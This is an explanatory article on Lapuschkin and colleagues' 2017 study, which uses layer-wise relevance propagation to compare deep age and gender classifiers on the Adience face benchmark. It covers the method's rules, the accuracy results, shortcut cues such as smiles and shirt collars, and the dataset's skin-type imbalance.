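# Lapuschkin and colleagues' 2017 study of age and gender classifiers with relevance propagation

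## What was the study, and how does relevance propagation work?

Automatic age and gender classification assigns a photograph of a face to an age group and to one of two genders. Since the mid-2010s the most accurate programs for this have been deep neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs and whose inner workings are hard to inspect. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017), by Sebastian Lapuschkin, Alexander Binder, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek, is a study of four such networks, published in the workshop proceedings of that year's International Conference on Computer Vision. Accuracy had risen quickly by then, but the published systems came with no account of which parts of a face led to the right answers. Lapuschkin and colleagues asked which facial features accurate classifiers use, and how this depends on the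 network's design, the preparation of the photographs and the weights from which training starts.

They measured accuracy under many combinations of these choices. They then used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the input pixels. This produces a heatmap for each photograph, with colours showing how much each pixel counted for or against the prediction.

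Lapuschkin works at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin and has led its research group on explainable AI since 2021, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2024). The institute now lists Samek as a second head of the group. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) introduced LRP, and Lapuschkin was its first author, under the earlier name Sebastian Bach. The 2017 study's four authors had all worked on the 2015 paper, so they were applying their own method. They justify choosing LRP by citing a comparison, also their own, in which it did better than rival methods.

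### The photographs and the earlier scores

The faces come from Adience, a benchmark that Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner introduced in *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces* (2014). It holds 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people. According to the dataset's page, *Unfiltered faces for gender and age classification*, the photographs come from Flickr albums that were uploaded automatically from iPhones, so pose, lighting and sharpness vary. Each photograph has one of two gender labels and belongs to one of eight age groups. The four youngest groups are 0–2, 4–6, 8–13 and 15–20, and the four oldest are 25–32, 38–43, 48–53, and 60 or over. In December 2014 the maintainers corrected some wrong gender labels that a user had noticed.

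Adience comes in five fixed parts, or splits. A researcher trains on four, tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has served once as the test, and averages the five results. No person appears in more than one part, so a network cannot score well by recognising people from its training photographs. The age groups differ greatly in size. *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images* (2026) gives counts for a subset of 11,299 frontal photographs, of which 3,298 show people aged 25–32 and only 551 show people aged 48–53. One of the five parts of that subset contains only one photograph of a child under three. A program that put everybody in the 25–32 group would be right about 29% of the time on this subset, which is a fairer baseline for age accuracy than the one in eight it would get if the groups were equal.

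Researchers can download the photographs in two forms. The first uses rotation alignment, which turns each picture so that the face is roughly level and keeps its proportions. The second uses in-plane alignment, which warps each face to place its features near fixed reference positions and can distort its proportions. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained on each form separately and also on a mixed set that combined both, with twice as many samples.

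Eidinger and colleagues published the first results on the Adience benchmark in 2014, with 45.1% of ages and 77.8% of genders right. Their system aligned the face, described its texture with hand-designed measures, and fed these to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, rather than a neural network. On the Gallagher set, an earlier collection of photographs, the same system got 66.6% of ages and 88.6% of genders right, which suggests how much harder Adience was. Levi and Hassner introduced neural networks to the benchmark in 2015 and got 50.7% for age and 86.8% for gender. A year later, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool reached 64.0% for age. Their 1-off accuracy, which also accepts an answer in a neighbouring age group, was 96.6%.

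The best reported accuracy for gender in 2017 was 91.0%, from a commercial system by Dehghan and colleagues. They reported training it on four million carefully labelled images, which they did not release, and they gave no details of the network. (Progress on age has been modest since then, with a 2023 model reaching 68.69%, according to *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images*.) Each of these systems differed from its predecessors in several ways at once, such as using a deeper network, training on other faces first, or straightening the photographs differently, so a developer could not tell from the scores alone which change had helped.

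### Networks, pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network is a chain of layers made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the convolutional layers of these networks, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative sum with zero. The first layer takes in the pixels, and the last gives a score for each class, such as "female" or "25–32". During training, a program compares the network's scores with the correct labels and adjusts all the weights slightly so that the right class scores higher, repeating this many thousands of times.

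In the lower layers of a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and each layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position. One filter might respond to a dark horizontal edge wherever it occurs, and higher layers combine such responses into larger shapes. Fully connected layers near the output, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, turn these shapes into class scores. The study covers four convolutional networks. Levi and Hassner had built AdienceNet for this benchmark, while CaffeNet, GoogleNet and VGG-16 are general-purpose image networks.

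A developer can start a network with random weights or with weights from a network that has already learned something else. Starting from learned weights is called pretraining, and the further training on the task of interest is called fine-tuning. Pretraining is useful because filters for edges, textures and shapes help with most pictures, so the network need not learn them again from a fairly small set of faces. Lapuschkin and colleagues used weights pretrained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs of general objects, and weights pretrained on *IMDB-WIKI*, ETH Zurich's set of 523,051 images of celebrities' faces from the film database IMDb and from Wikipedia. The makers of *IMDB-WIKI* calculated each age from the person's date of birth and the date of the picture. They warn that they cannot vouch for these ages, since many of the images are film stills and a film may take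 a long time to produce.

### How LRP divides a score

A linear classifier needs no special method to explain its output. It multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the products, so input i contributes w_i x_i to the score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts from this case and presents LRP as its extension to networks of many layers. On this view, an input matters if the model has a weight for it and it is present in the picture.

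LRP differs from sensitivity analysis, an older technique that measures how the score would respond to a slight change in a pixel. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a picture of a car. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make the picture more or less like a car, while LRP is meant to show what makes it a car in the first place. In an example from Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, LRP marks the scooter in a photograph, while sensitivity analysis marks stretches of empty street, because drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score.

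LRP starts with a forward pass, in which the network computes a score f(x) for the photograph x. That score is the total relevance to be shared out. The gait study uses the score from before the softmax, the last step in many classifiers, which converts raw scores into probabilities. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* notes that the method can give a heatmap for any class the network could have predicted, not only the winning one.

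Now take a single neuron j that has already received a relevance R_j from the layer above. In the forward pass each neuron i of the layer below had contributed some amount z_ij to it, namely the activation of i times the weight between the two. Write z_j for the sum of those contributions. Neuron i then gets back the same fraction of the relevance as it had supplied of the sum:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

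Most neurons feed many others, so neuron i collects a portion from each neuron j to which it contributed, and its own relevance is the total of these portions:

R_i = Σ_j R(i←j)

The procedure repeats layer by layer down to the pixels. Each neuron's fractions add up to 1, so the relevance it passes down equals the relevance it had. This conservation property also holds for whole layers, so the relevance in every layer sums to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where current may branch but the amount leaving each junction equals the amount that entered.

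Conservation alone does not determine the heatmap. Bach and colleagues defined LRP in 2015 as a set of constraints and said that different algorithms, with different results, could satisfy them. For example, a rule that gave every input an equal share would conserve relevance but reveal nothing about what the neuron had done with those inputs. The heatmap therefore depends on the rule, and anyone using LRP has to choose one for each type of layer.

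### The rules in the 2017 study

In the fully connected layers Lapuschkin and colleagues used the epsilon rule. It is the basic formula above with the bias b_j and a small number ε added to the denominator:

R(i←j) = z_ij / (b_j + Σ_i z_ij ± ε) · R_j

Lapuschkin and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and gave it the same sign as the rest of the denominator. Positive and negative contributions sometimes nearly cancel, and without ε, dividing by a number close to zero would produce enormous relevance values. They say they used the rule in these layers because it stays true to the weighted sums the layers compute.

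For the convolutional layers they chose the alpha-beta rule, which treats the positive contributions (z⁺) and the negative ones (z⁻) separately:

R(i←j) = (α · z⁺_ij / Σ_i z⁺_ij + β · z⁻_ij / Σ_i z⁻_ij) · R_j

Conservation requires that α and β add up to 1. The study uses β = −1, so α = 2. Samek and colleagues and many others write the same setting as α = 2, β = 1 because they put a minus sign in front of the second term.

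In some of the lowest layers, Lapuschkin and colleagues spread each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs instead of using either rule. The filters in the lowest layers of the four networks range from 2 to 11 pixels in width, and without this step the heatmaps would have been coarser for some networks than for others because of filter size rather than anything in the faces. Finally, they added up the relevance of each pixel's colour channels and drew positive totals in hot colours and negative totals in cold colours.

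A single neuron can show how much the rules differ. Suppose it has no bias and three inputs that contribute +4, +2 and −1, for a sum of 5. Suppose also that it receives a relevance of 5 from the layer above.

| Contribution of the input | Epsilon rule (ε = 0.01) | Alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = −1) | Even spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 3.99 | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| +2 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −5.00 | 1.67 |
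| Total | 4.99 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The epsilon rule gives each input a relevance very close to its contribution. The alpha-beta rule first doubles the relevance to 10 and splits it four to two between the positive inputs, then assigns −5 to the only negative input. All the totals are about 5, but the alpha-beta rule makes the evidence against the prediction five times as large. The −5 also doesn't measure how strongly the third input counted against the prediction, since that input would have received −5 even if it had contributed −0.1 instead of −1, with the relevance still at 5. The strength of the cold areas in the study's heatmaps comes partly from this choice of β.

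With α = 1 and β = 0, the three inputs would get 3.33, 1.67 and 0, and the rule would produce no cold colours. Montavon and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the face study, report that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet but α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied α = 2 to every network. This means the networks were compared under the same rule, but some of the difference between two networks' heatmaps may come from how well the rule suits each of them.

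Researchers have continued to mix rules in this way. A later study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used the same combination of epsilon and alpha-beta rules, though with ε = 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that heatmaps from mixed rules follow a model's behaviour more closely than those from any single rule, although researchers still disagree about how faithful LRP is in general. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that users should justify the rule they choose for each layer. The 2017 study only partly meets that standard, because it gives a reason for each rule but doesn't test how the heatmaps would look under other settings.

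In the study's general equations, the relevance of the pixels adds up to exactly f(x), but in a working network this conservation holds only approximately. One cause is the bias. If the neuron in the example has a bias of +1, its sum rises to 6. The three inputs contribute only five sixths of that sum, so they receive about 4.17 of the neuron's 5 units of relevance. The other 0.83 stays with the bias, which doesn't correspond to any pixel. If the bias is −1, the sum falls to 4 and the inputs together receive 6.25 units, more than the neuron's original 5.

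The other cause of lost relevance is ε. In the example it absorbs about 0.01 of the relevance, which hardly matters. If the contributions had almost cancelled and left a sum of 0.05, the same ε would have absorbed a sixth of the relevance. The alpha-beta rule avoids these losses in the form Lapuschkin and colleagues print, which omits the bias, but not in the 2015 version, which includes it. Bach and colleagues mention that a user can redistribute the bias's share to the inputs. Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping biases at zero or below during training, which doesn't help with downloaded weights. A small loss makes little difference when looking at where on a face the relevance lies. It would matter more to someone who added up the relevance of, say, the hair and compared the sums between networks, which the 2017 study does not attempt.

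## How did network, face alignment and pretraining affect accuracy?

Lapuschkin and colleagues combined four networks with three kinds of training set and three kinds of starting weights. They ran 19 of the 36 possible combinations, each for age and for gender.

The smallest network, AdienceNet, has three convolutional layers. CaffeNet is similar but has five, with larger filters in the first layer (11 pixels wide instead of 7) and eight times as many neurons in the fully connected layers below the output. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with very small filters. GoogleNet has 22 layers and applies filters of several sizes in parallel, then joins their results.

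The study did not test every combination of network, alignment and pretraining. AdienceNet always started from random weights because no pretrained ones were available. Only VGG-16 started from IMDB-WIKI weights, and it took so long to train that Lapuschkin and colleagues never started it from random ones. They also never trained it on rotation-aligned faces alone. Rothe and colleagues had used rotation alone when they reached 64.0% for age with the same network, so the 2017 attempt to replicate their result used different training data.

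The study averaged each network's predictions over ten versions of every test photograph, made up of crops from the four corners and the centre and their mirror images. The scores below are averages over Adience's five splits, taken after a fixed number of training steps rather than when each network scored best. The test photographs were rotation-aligned for networks trained on the mixed set and had the same alignment as the training photographs for all other networks.

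| Starting weights | Training faces | AdienceNet | CaffeNet | GoogleNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | In-plane | 51.4 / 88.1 | 52.1 / 87.4 | 54.3 / 87.9 | – |
| Random | Rotation | 51.9 / 88.3 | 52.3 / 87.8 | 53.3 / 88.9 | – |
| Random | Mixed | 53.6 / 89.0 | 54.3 / 88.8 | 56.2 / 89.7 | – |
| ImageNet | In-plane | – | 51.6 / 89.9 | 56.2 / 91.0 | 53.6 / 92.0 |
| ImageNet | Rotation | – | 52.1 / 90.6 | 57.4 / 91.6 | – |
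| ImageNet | Mixed | – | 52.8 / 90.6 | 58.5 / 91.7 | 56.5 / 92.6 |
| IMDB-WIKI | In-plane | – | – | – | 59.7 / 90.5 |
| IMDB-WIKI | Mixed | – | – | – | 62.8 / 92.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent, age / gender. A dash marks a combination that nobody ran.*

VGG-16 was the most accurate network on both tasks, scoring 92.6% for gender and 62.8% for age (95.8% 1-off). Its gender score and two of the GoogleNet scores were higher than the 91.0% of Dehghan and colleagues' commercial system. Dehghan and colleagues had reported 88.75% for Rothe's network on gender. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought that figure was too low, and their own version of the network reached 92.2%. Their best age score was 1.2 points below Rothe's.

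Lapuschkin and colleagues also reran Levi and Hassner's AdienceNet with the original code, and their accuracy was 1.2 points higher on age and 1.5 points higher on gender than Levi and Hassner had reported. Two laboratories can evidently differ by more than a point on nominally the same experiment, and several of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

### Does accuracy follow depth?

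Lapuschkin and colleagues write that performance correlates with the depth of the network. CaffeNet is less accurate than GoogleNet and VGG-16 in every comparison the table allows, but the gap depends heavily on the starting weights. On age, GoogleNet leads CaffeNet by 1.0 to 2.2 points when both start from random weights and by 4.6 to 5.7 points when both start from ImageNet weights.

Deeper networks were not always more accurate. AdienceNet, the shallowest of the four, beats CaffeNet on gender under all three alignments, though by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. With ImageNet weights and mixed training data, GoogleNet beats VGG-16 on age (58.5% against 56.5%) but loses to it on gender (91.7% against 92.6%), so no ranking by depth can fit both tasks. VGG-16 ranks first on age only with IMDB-WIKI weights, which the study did not use with GoogleNet. The four networks also differ in filter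 size, width and how their layers connect, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

### Stretched faces

Networks trained and tested on rotation-aligned faces were more accurate than those using in-plane-aligned faces in nine of the ten comparisons the table allows, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The exception was GoogleNet with random weights, which was a point less accurate on age with rotation alignment.

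Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the harm to the reference positions, which suit adult faces. Fitting a small child's face to these positions stretches it vertically and gives the head the wrong proportions for the child's age group. The paper includes five photographs of children aged 0–2 that the classifier got right under rotation alignment but placed at least one age group too high under in-plane alignment. GoogleNet put one of these infants in the 8–13 group. In other examples, the alignment failed and left the face badly skewed.

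The explanation is plausible. A network trained on in-plane faces has stretched infants in its training data, but it still loses a cue to age, because the warping removes much of the difference in shape between a baby's head and an older child's. However, the evidence is a handful of chosen pictures. Accuracy for each age group under the two alignments would show whether the losses fall on small children, but Lapuschkin and colleagues don't report it. Gender accuracy also dropped slightly under in-plane alignment, and a missing age cue does not obviously explain that.

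Mixing the two versions raised accuracy further. Compared with rotation alone, the gain on age was 1.7 to 2.9 points for networks that started from random weights and about one point for those that started from ImageNet weights. On gender it was a point or less, and the pretrained CaffeNet gained nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons: there were more samples, and their variety taught the network features that work with either alignment. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. A control with the same number of samples, such as rotation-aligned faces plus slightly shifted or recoloured copies, would have helped. VGG-16's gain on age looks larger, at about three points, but it is measured against in-plane alignment, which was the weaker starting point.

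Differences of half a point are hard to judge from the 2017 tables, which give averages but not the spread between the five splits. Levi and Hassner's earlier results had a standard deviation of 5.1 points for age and 1.4 for gender, according to the list of past scores in *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images*. The effect of alignment is small beside those figures, but they are too harsh a standard, because part of the spread probably comes from some splits being harder for every network, and all the networks here were tested on the same five. A better measure would be the difference between two networks on each split, which the tables don't contain. Rotation's nine wins out of ten are some evidence that it helps, though weaker than nine independent wins would be, because the same people appear in every comparison. AdienceNet's lead of 0.2 points over CaffeNet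 is very weak evidence that it is the more accurate network.

### Starting weights

Pretraining on faces had the largest effect in the table. Starting from IMDB-WIKI weights instead of ImageNet weights raised VGG-16's age accuracy by 6.1 points with in-plane faces and 6.3 points with the mixed set. Rothe and colleagues had started from ImageNet weights before training on IMDB-WIKI, so this is the gain from adding half a million faces with ages to general pretraining. The gain outweighed bad alignment, because VGG-16 with IMDB-WIKI weights and in-plane faces (59.7%) beat every network that started from ImageNet, whatever faces that network was trained on.

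For gender, the same weights lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 1.5 points on in-plane aligned faces and 0.4 on the mixed set. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet weights were already good and that learning to tell ages apart does little to help tell men from women.

Starting from ImageNet weights raised GoogleNet's accuracy in every comparison, by 1.9 to 4.1 points on age and 2.0 to 3.1 on gender. CaffeNet gained about as much on gender but lost 0.2 to 1.5 points on age. The paper's tentative explanation is that CaffeNet's weights were worse. On ImageNet itself, the right label is missing from CaffeNet's five best guesses for 19.6% of pictures, compared with 6.6% for GoogleNet. Worse weights would account for CaffeNet's loss on age, but they should also have limited its gain on gender, which was about as large as GoogleNet's.

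A 2026 experiment on the frontal Adience photographs suggests that the pretraining task matters as well as the pretraining images. *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images* compares random weights, ImageNet weights, and weights from networks trained first on ImageNet and then to recognise individual people. With these three starts, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, reached 34.2%, 48.7% and 56.8% accuracy on age, and 67.6%, 81.9% and 88.1% on gender. Pretraining on faces therefore helped with gender as well as age, whereas pretraining on the age-labelled IMDB-WIKI faces in the 2017 study did not help with gender. The scores from random weights are far below those of 2017, probably because this training used fewer photographs and made at most 15 passes through them, which would also have widened the gap between random and pretrained starts.

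### Training on one alignment, testing on the other

Lapuschkin and colleagues then swapped the test sets for every network except VGG-16. They gave networks trained on in-plane faces the rotation-aligned test photographs, and vice versa. Only the geometry of the photographs changes, so a large drop in accuracy means that a network depends on one way of preparing the faces.

| Starting weights | Training faces | CaffeNet, matching test → swapped test | GoogleNet, matching test → swapped test |
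|---|---|---|---|
| Random | In-plane | 52.1 → 40.3 | 54.3 → 44.6 |
| Random | Rotation | 52.3 → 46.1 | 53.3 → 46.4 |
| ImageNet | In-plane | 51.6 → 45.2 | 56.2 → 49.4 |
| ImageNet | Rotation | 52.1 → 48.8 | 57.4 → 53.6 |

*Age accuracy in per cent.*

These drops are much bigger than the differences on matching data. GoogleNet trained from scratch on in-plane faces fell by almost ten points to 44.6%, below the 45.1% of the hand-designed system of 2014, and AdienceNet and CaffeNet fell even lower. The pretrained GoogleNet trained on rotation-aligned faces fell by less than four points. Pretraining reduced GoogleNet's drop by about three points under either alignment, and training on rotation-aligned faces instead of in-plane ones reduced it by about as much again. Pretraining on ImageNet did not improve CaffeNet's age accuracy on matching data, the ordinary benchmark, but it roughly halved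 the drop on swapped data.

Lapuschkin and colleagues report that pretrained networks that were trained on rotated faces and tested on in-plane faces matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and tested on the same kind of faces they were trained on. This is true in three of the four cases when the comparison is with networks trained from scratch and tested on rotated faces. GoogleNet reached 53.6% on age against 53.3%, and 90.0% on gender against 88.9%. CaffeNet reached 88.5% on gender against 87.8%, but only 48.8% on age against 52.3%. GoogleNet also falls short on age when compared with a GoogleNet trained from scratch and tested on in-plane faces, which scored 54.3%.

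Mixed training, which used both in-plane and rotated faces, was the simplest remedy. Networks trained this way scored less than one point lower on in-plane test faces than on rotated ones.

### Later comparisons

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) varied the same three choices one at a time, using face datasets other than Adience. They object that newer methods, like the early Adience systems, often differ in several parts at once. They measured the average error in years, mostly with ResNet-50.

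Pretraining data mattered most. On CLAP2016, a set of fewer than 8,000 images, the error was 8.73 years from random weights, 5.96 after pretraining on ImageNet, and 4.49 after pretraining on ImageNet and then IMDB-WIKI. The order was the same on all six collections used for training, though on the far larger MORPH, pretraining reduced the error by only 0.2 years in total. The network's design had a less consistent effect. The errors of VGG-16 and the much deeper ResNet-50 differed by at most 0.26 years on every collection. A vision transformer, a newer design, had an error of 8.55 years on CLAP2016 after IMDB-WIKI pretraining, but 3.38 when it started with weights learned from 50 million face images.

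Alignment made little difference, changing the error by at most 0.19 years whether faces were left as the detector had cropped them, rotated, or also standardised in position and size. This is consistent with the 2017 result, because none of these procedures stretches a face and all the networks in this test had IMDB-WIKI pretraining, which in 2017 had compensated for much worse preparation.

Recent scores on Adience also depend on pretraining on a huge scale. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *D3O*, started with CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions. It reached 64.1% accuracy on age with ordinary fine-tuning, matching Rothe's 2016 result, and 69.7% with their own training method (standard deviation 4.8 points between splits). Lee, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Order Learning*, report an average error of 0.26 age groups. Judging by its exact and 1-off accuracy,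 the best 2017 network had an average error of at least 0.41 groups.

The highest recent figures come from multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, tested four fairly small open models on the official Adience splits. With a plain question, the models got 45% to 58% of ages right. With a carefully written prompt and no training on Adience, one of them reached 69.2%, compared with VGG-16's 62.8%. A small trained add-on that uses the model's internal activations to correct its answer raised the best score to 80.9%.

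*OrderChain* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.2% age accuracy from a fine-tuned model that narrows the age range step by step. Li and colleagues applied that method to their four models and got 68% to 79%, so 93.2% is an outlier for now. Gender scores have risen to between 96% and 98%, though some of these come from different splits of the data or from training on large outside collections.

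## Which facial features and biases did the networks rely on?

Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to compare different networks, GoogleNet with and without pretraining, and two kinds of pretraining for age. They show a few photographs for each comparison and don't count how often a pattern occurs, so their observations about facial features come from individual examples.

### The 2017 heatmaps

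Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the most accurate gender classifiers built on CaffeNet, GoogleNet and VGG-16. In all three, the evidence for "female" came mainly from the hairline and the eyes, and the evidence for "male" from the lower half of the face. CaffeNet's relevance was concentrated in isolated spots, especially for men, and its heatmaps had stronger cold areas. The researchers take the cold areas as a sign that its predictions were less certain. They also write that deeper networks had more structured heatmaps.

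Some of this difference comes from filter size. Lapuschkin and colleagues spread relevance evenly in some of the lowest layers, but they still attribute the smoother heatmaps to smaller filters that move across the image in smaller steps. CaffeNet's patchy heatmaps could therefore mean that it used a few isolated details, or could partly reflect its coarse filters. The cold areas are also hard to interpret, because the alpha-beta rule can exaggerate them. The finding that the networks used the hairline and eyes to identify women and the lower face to identify men is more secure, since it appeared in three networks with very different filters.

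Comparing two versions of GoogleNet avoids the filter problem. When it started from random weights, GoogleNet relied on eyebrows and lips for women, and on the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. With ImageNet pretraining, it used larger parts of the face. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network without pretraining had overfitted, meaning that it relied on the few details most closely associated with each gender in its training photographs. Such a network is prone to mistakes when one of these details appears on a face of the other gender, for example when a woman has tied her hair back and her ears show.

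When the test sets were swapped, so that the faces were aligned differently from those used in training, GoogleNet lost 2.9 to 4.4 points of gender accuracy without pretraining and 1.4 to 1.6 points with it. The larger loss is what one would expect if the network without pretraining depended on fewer features, but it doesn't show that ears or lips were the features that failed.

For age, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two versions of VGG-16. Relevance propagation showed that the version pretrained only on ImageNet used clothing and background objects as well as the face. The version also pretrained on IMDB-WIKI, where it learned to sort celebrities' faces into 101 ages, relied mainly on facial features. Clothes carry some information about age, so using them can raise accuracy on a benchmark, but a network that depends on them will do worse wherever people dress differently.

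### Smiles and glasses

Samek, Montavon and colleagues reported the finding about smiling in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods in which they used an Adience age classifier as a worked example. Lapuschkin and Müller also co-wrote the review. The 2017 paper does not mention smiling. The classifier in the review was a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, with 56.5% accuracy and 90.0% 1-off accuracy. It may well be the same network as the 2017 VGG-16 with ImageNet weights and the mixed training set, which had the same two scores.

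Samek and colleagues made heatmaps of one photograph of a bald man for several age groups, not only the one the network had chosen. His bald head counted for both 0–2 and 60+, and against 25–32. His mouth and chin counted against 0–2 more than against 60+, and for 25–32. Baldness alone would not separate babies from old men, but the network could tell them apart by combining it with the lower face. The researchers could read these patterns only after changing the LRP rules. When they used the epsilon rule in every layer, positive and negative relevance alternated so often that they could not tell which features mattered.

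They then looked at four more photographs, one of a woman in the 60+ group and three of a man aged 48–53 who smiles more broadly in some than in others. The heatmaps were all for the 60+ group, and they showed a broad smile counting as evidence against that group. Samek and colleagues call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people's faces and posture. A network with such a strategy gets right answers by using a feature that happens to occur with the class in the data.

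Four photographs of two people are weak evidence for a general rule about smiling. The man is also not over 60, so in his case the evidence against 60+ pushed the network towards the right answer, though for a poor reason. Almost everything else in these pictures supported 60+, and Samek and colleagues accept that other features may have outweighed the smile. They expect smiles to cause errors in less clear-cut cases and accuracy to drop sharply on a dataset with more smiling old people, but they tested neither prediction.

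They give the very unequal sizes of Adience's age groups as one reason for the smile effect. This can only be part of the explanation, because a small 60+ group does not by itself teach a network that old people don't smile. Smiles would also have to be rarer among the over-60s in the training photographs than among younger people, which could easily happen by chance in a small group. The review gives no count of smiles by age.

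To correct this, Lapuschkin and colleagues added a second round of pretraining on IMDB-WIKI, from which they removed many pictures of people at the most common ages, leaving about 260,000 pictures. They assumed that older celebrities, often photographed at public events, smile more than the older people in Adience, but again they did not count the smiling faces. After this pretraining, the smile no longer counted as evidence against the 60+ age group, and in the woman's picture the relevance moved from her hair and clothes to her face and neck. Accuracy rose to 63.0%, and 1-off accuracy to 96.0%.

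Pretraining on IMDB-WIKI also gave the network many more faces with known ages, so the 6.5-point gain cannot be credited entirely to the loss of the smile effect. Pretraining without the dataset's smiling older people would have separated the two influences. If the smile effect had then returned while accuracy stayed near 63%, its loss would have had little to do with the gain.

The new network apparently relied on glasses when classifying older men. Samek and colleagues treat this as another Clever Hans strategy and suggest that better pretraining may not be enough to remove such strategies altogether. They don't report how often this happened or how many errors it caused.

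### Shirt collars

Clothing also affected gender classification. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, trained another VGG-16 on four of Adience's five parts and classified gender with 94.0% accuracy on the fifth. Shirt collars are common on men in Adience but rare on women, and the network used a collar as evidence for "male". It could therefore mistake a woman in a collared shirt for a man.

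Anders and colleagues tried to remove this cue without retraining the network. They hand-picked two sets of photographs of men, one with collars and one without, and recorded each photograph's activations in a chosen layer. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector v that points in the direction activations move when a collar is present.

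From then on, an extra step after that layer changes the activations a of every photograph:

h(a) = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here z is the average activation of the photographs without collars. The second term removes the part of a that lies along the collar direction v, and the third adds back the average amount for photographs without collars. If a photograph measures 14 along v and the collar-free average is 4, the step subtracts 10 units of v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. (The preprint prints a minus sign before the last term, but it must be a plus for the result to match the collar-free average.) The later layers then work as before, on activations that no longer differ along v.

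To check whether v represented a male feature, the researchers added it to the activations of all the test photographs. In a deep layer, this raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. At the level of raw pixels, it lowered the probability to 0.32, so v did not represent a male feature there. This is unsurprising because collars differ in position, shape and colour between photographs.

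Even in the deep layer, v included more than collars. When the researchers added v and then applied the projection, the average probability of "male" was 0.40 instead of returning to 0.51. Anders and colleagues suggest that the network may have depended heavily on collars, or that v had also picked up other features common among men with collars. Their heatmaps support the second explanation, because the projection also suppressed uncovered ears, one of the male cues identified in the 2017 study.

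The method was less reliable for women, mainly because v came only from photographs of men, as there were too few women with collars to learn from. In one picture of a woman with a collar, the collar's relevance even rose after the projection, which acted mostly on her eyes and hairline. In others, the collar detector responded to the shape of long hair or to a pearl necklace. Removing the necklace's contribution corrected one woman's classification, but only because the detector had mistaken the necklace for a collar.

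The projection was meant to protect women from a stereotype about clothes. In the deep layer, it corrected 8.4% of the network's errors on men and 3.1% of its errors on women, but it also turned 0.4% of the correct answers for men and 0.9% for women into errors. Because correct answers far outnumbered errors, overall accuracy fell. If the network had originally misclassified 6% of each gender, in line with its overall accuracy, the projection would have corrected about two out of 1,000 women and newly misclassified about eight, leaving women slightly worse off. Out of 1,000 men, it would have corrected about five and newly misclassified about four.

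Anders and colleagues acknowledge that whether a feature counts as Clever Hans often depends on what people expect a model to use. A collar is a fairly clear case, since anyone can wear one. Glasses are a less clear case when a model predicts age, because many people start wearing them as they get older.

### Skin type in Adience

A heatmap can reveal a cue that a network uses, but not how well the network works for people who are rare in the data. Adience has few people with darker skin. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) classified one photograph of each of 2,194 people in the dataset using dermatologists' six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale. They counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

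| Group | Share of people in Adience |
|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned women | 44.6% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 41.6% |
| Darker-skinned women | 7.4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.4% |

In all, 1,892 people (86.2%) had lighter skin and 302 had darker skin. One researcher labelled everyone from photographs, so the shares are approximate, but the imbalance is far too large to be the result of labelling errors.

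Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. On these portraits, three commercial gender classifiers misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru did not test the 2017 networks, so these error rates do not apply to them.

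Lapuschkin and colleagues don't report accuracy separately by skin type or gender, so there could be a similar gap that their scores don't show. A network that misclassified 30% of darker-skinned women and 5% of everyone else would still classify about 93% of Adience photographs correctly, if each group's share of the photographs matched its share of the people in them. That is slightly better than VGG-16's best gender score in the 2017 study.

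### Experiments that alter the face

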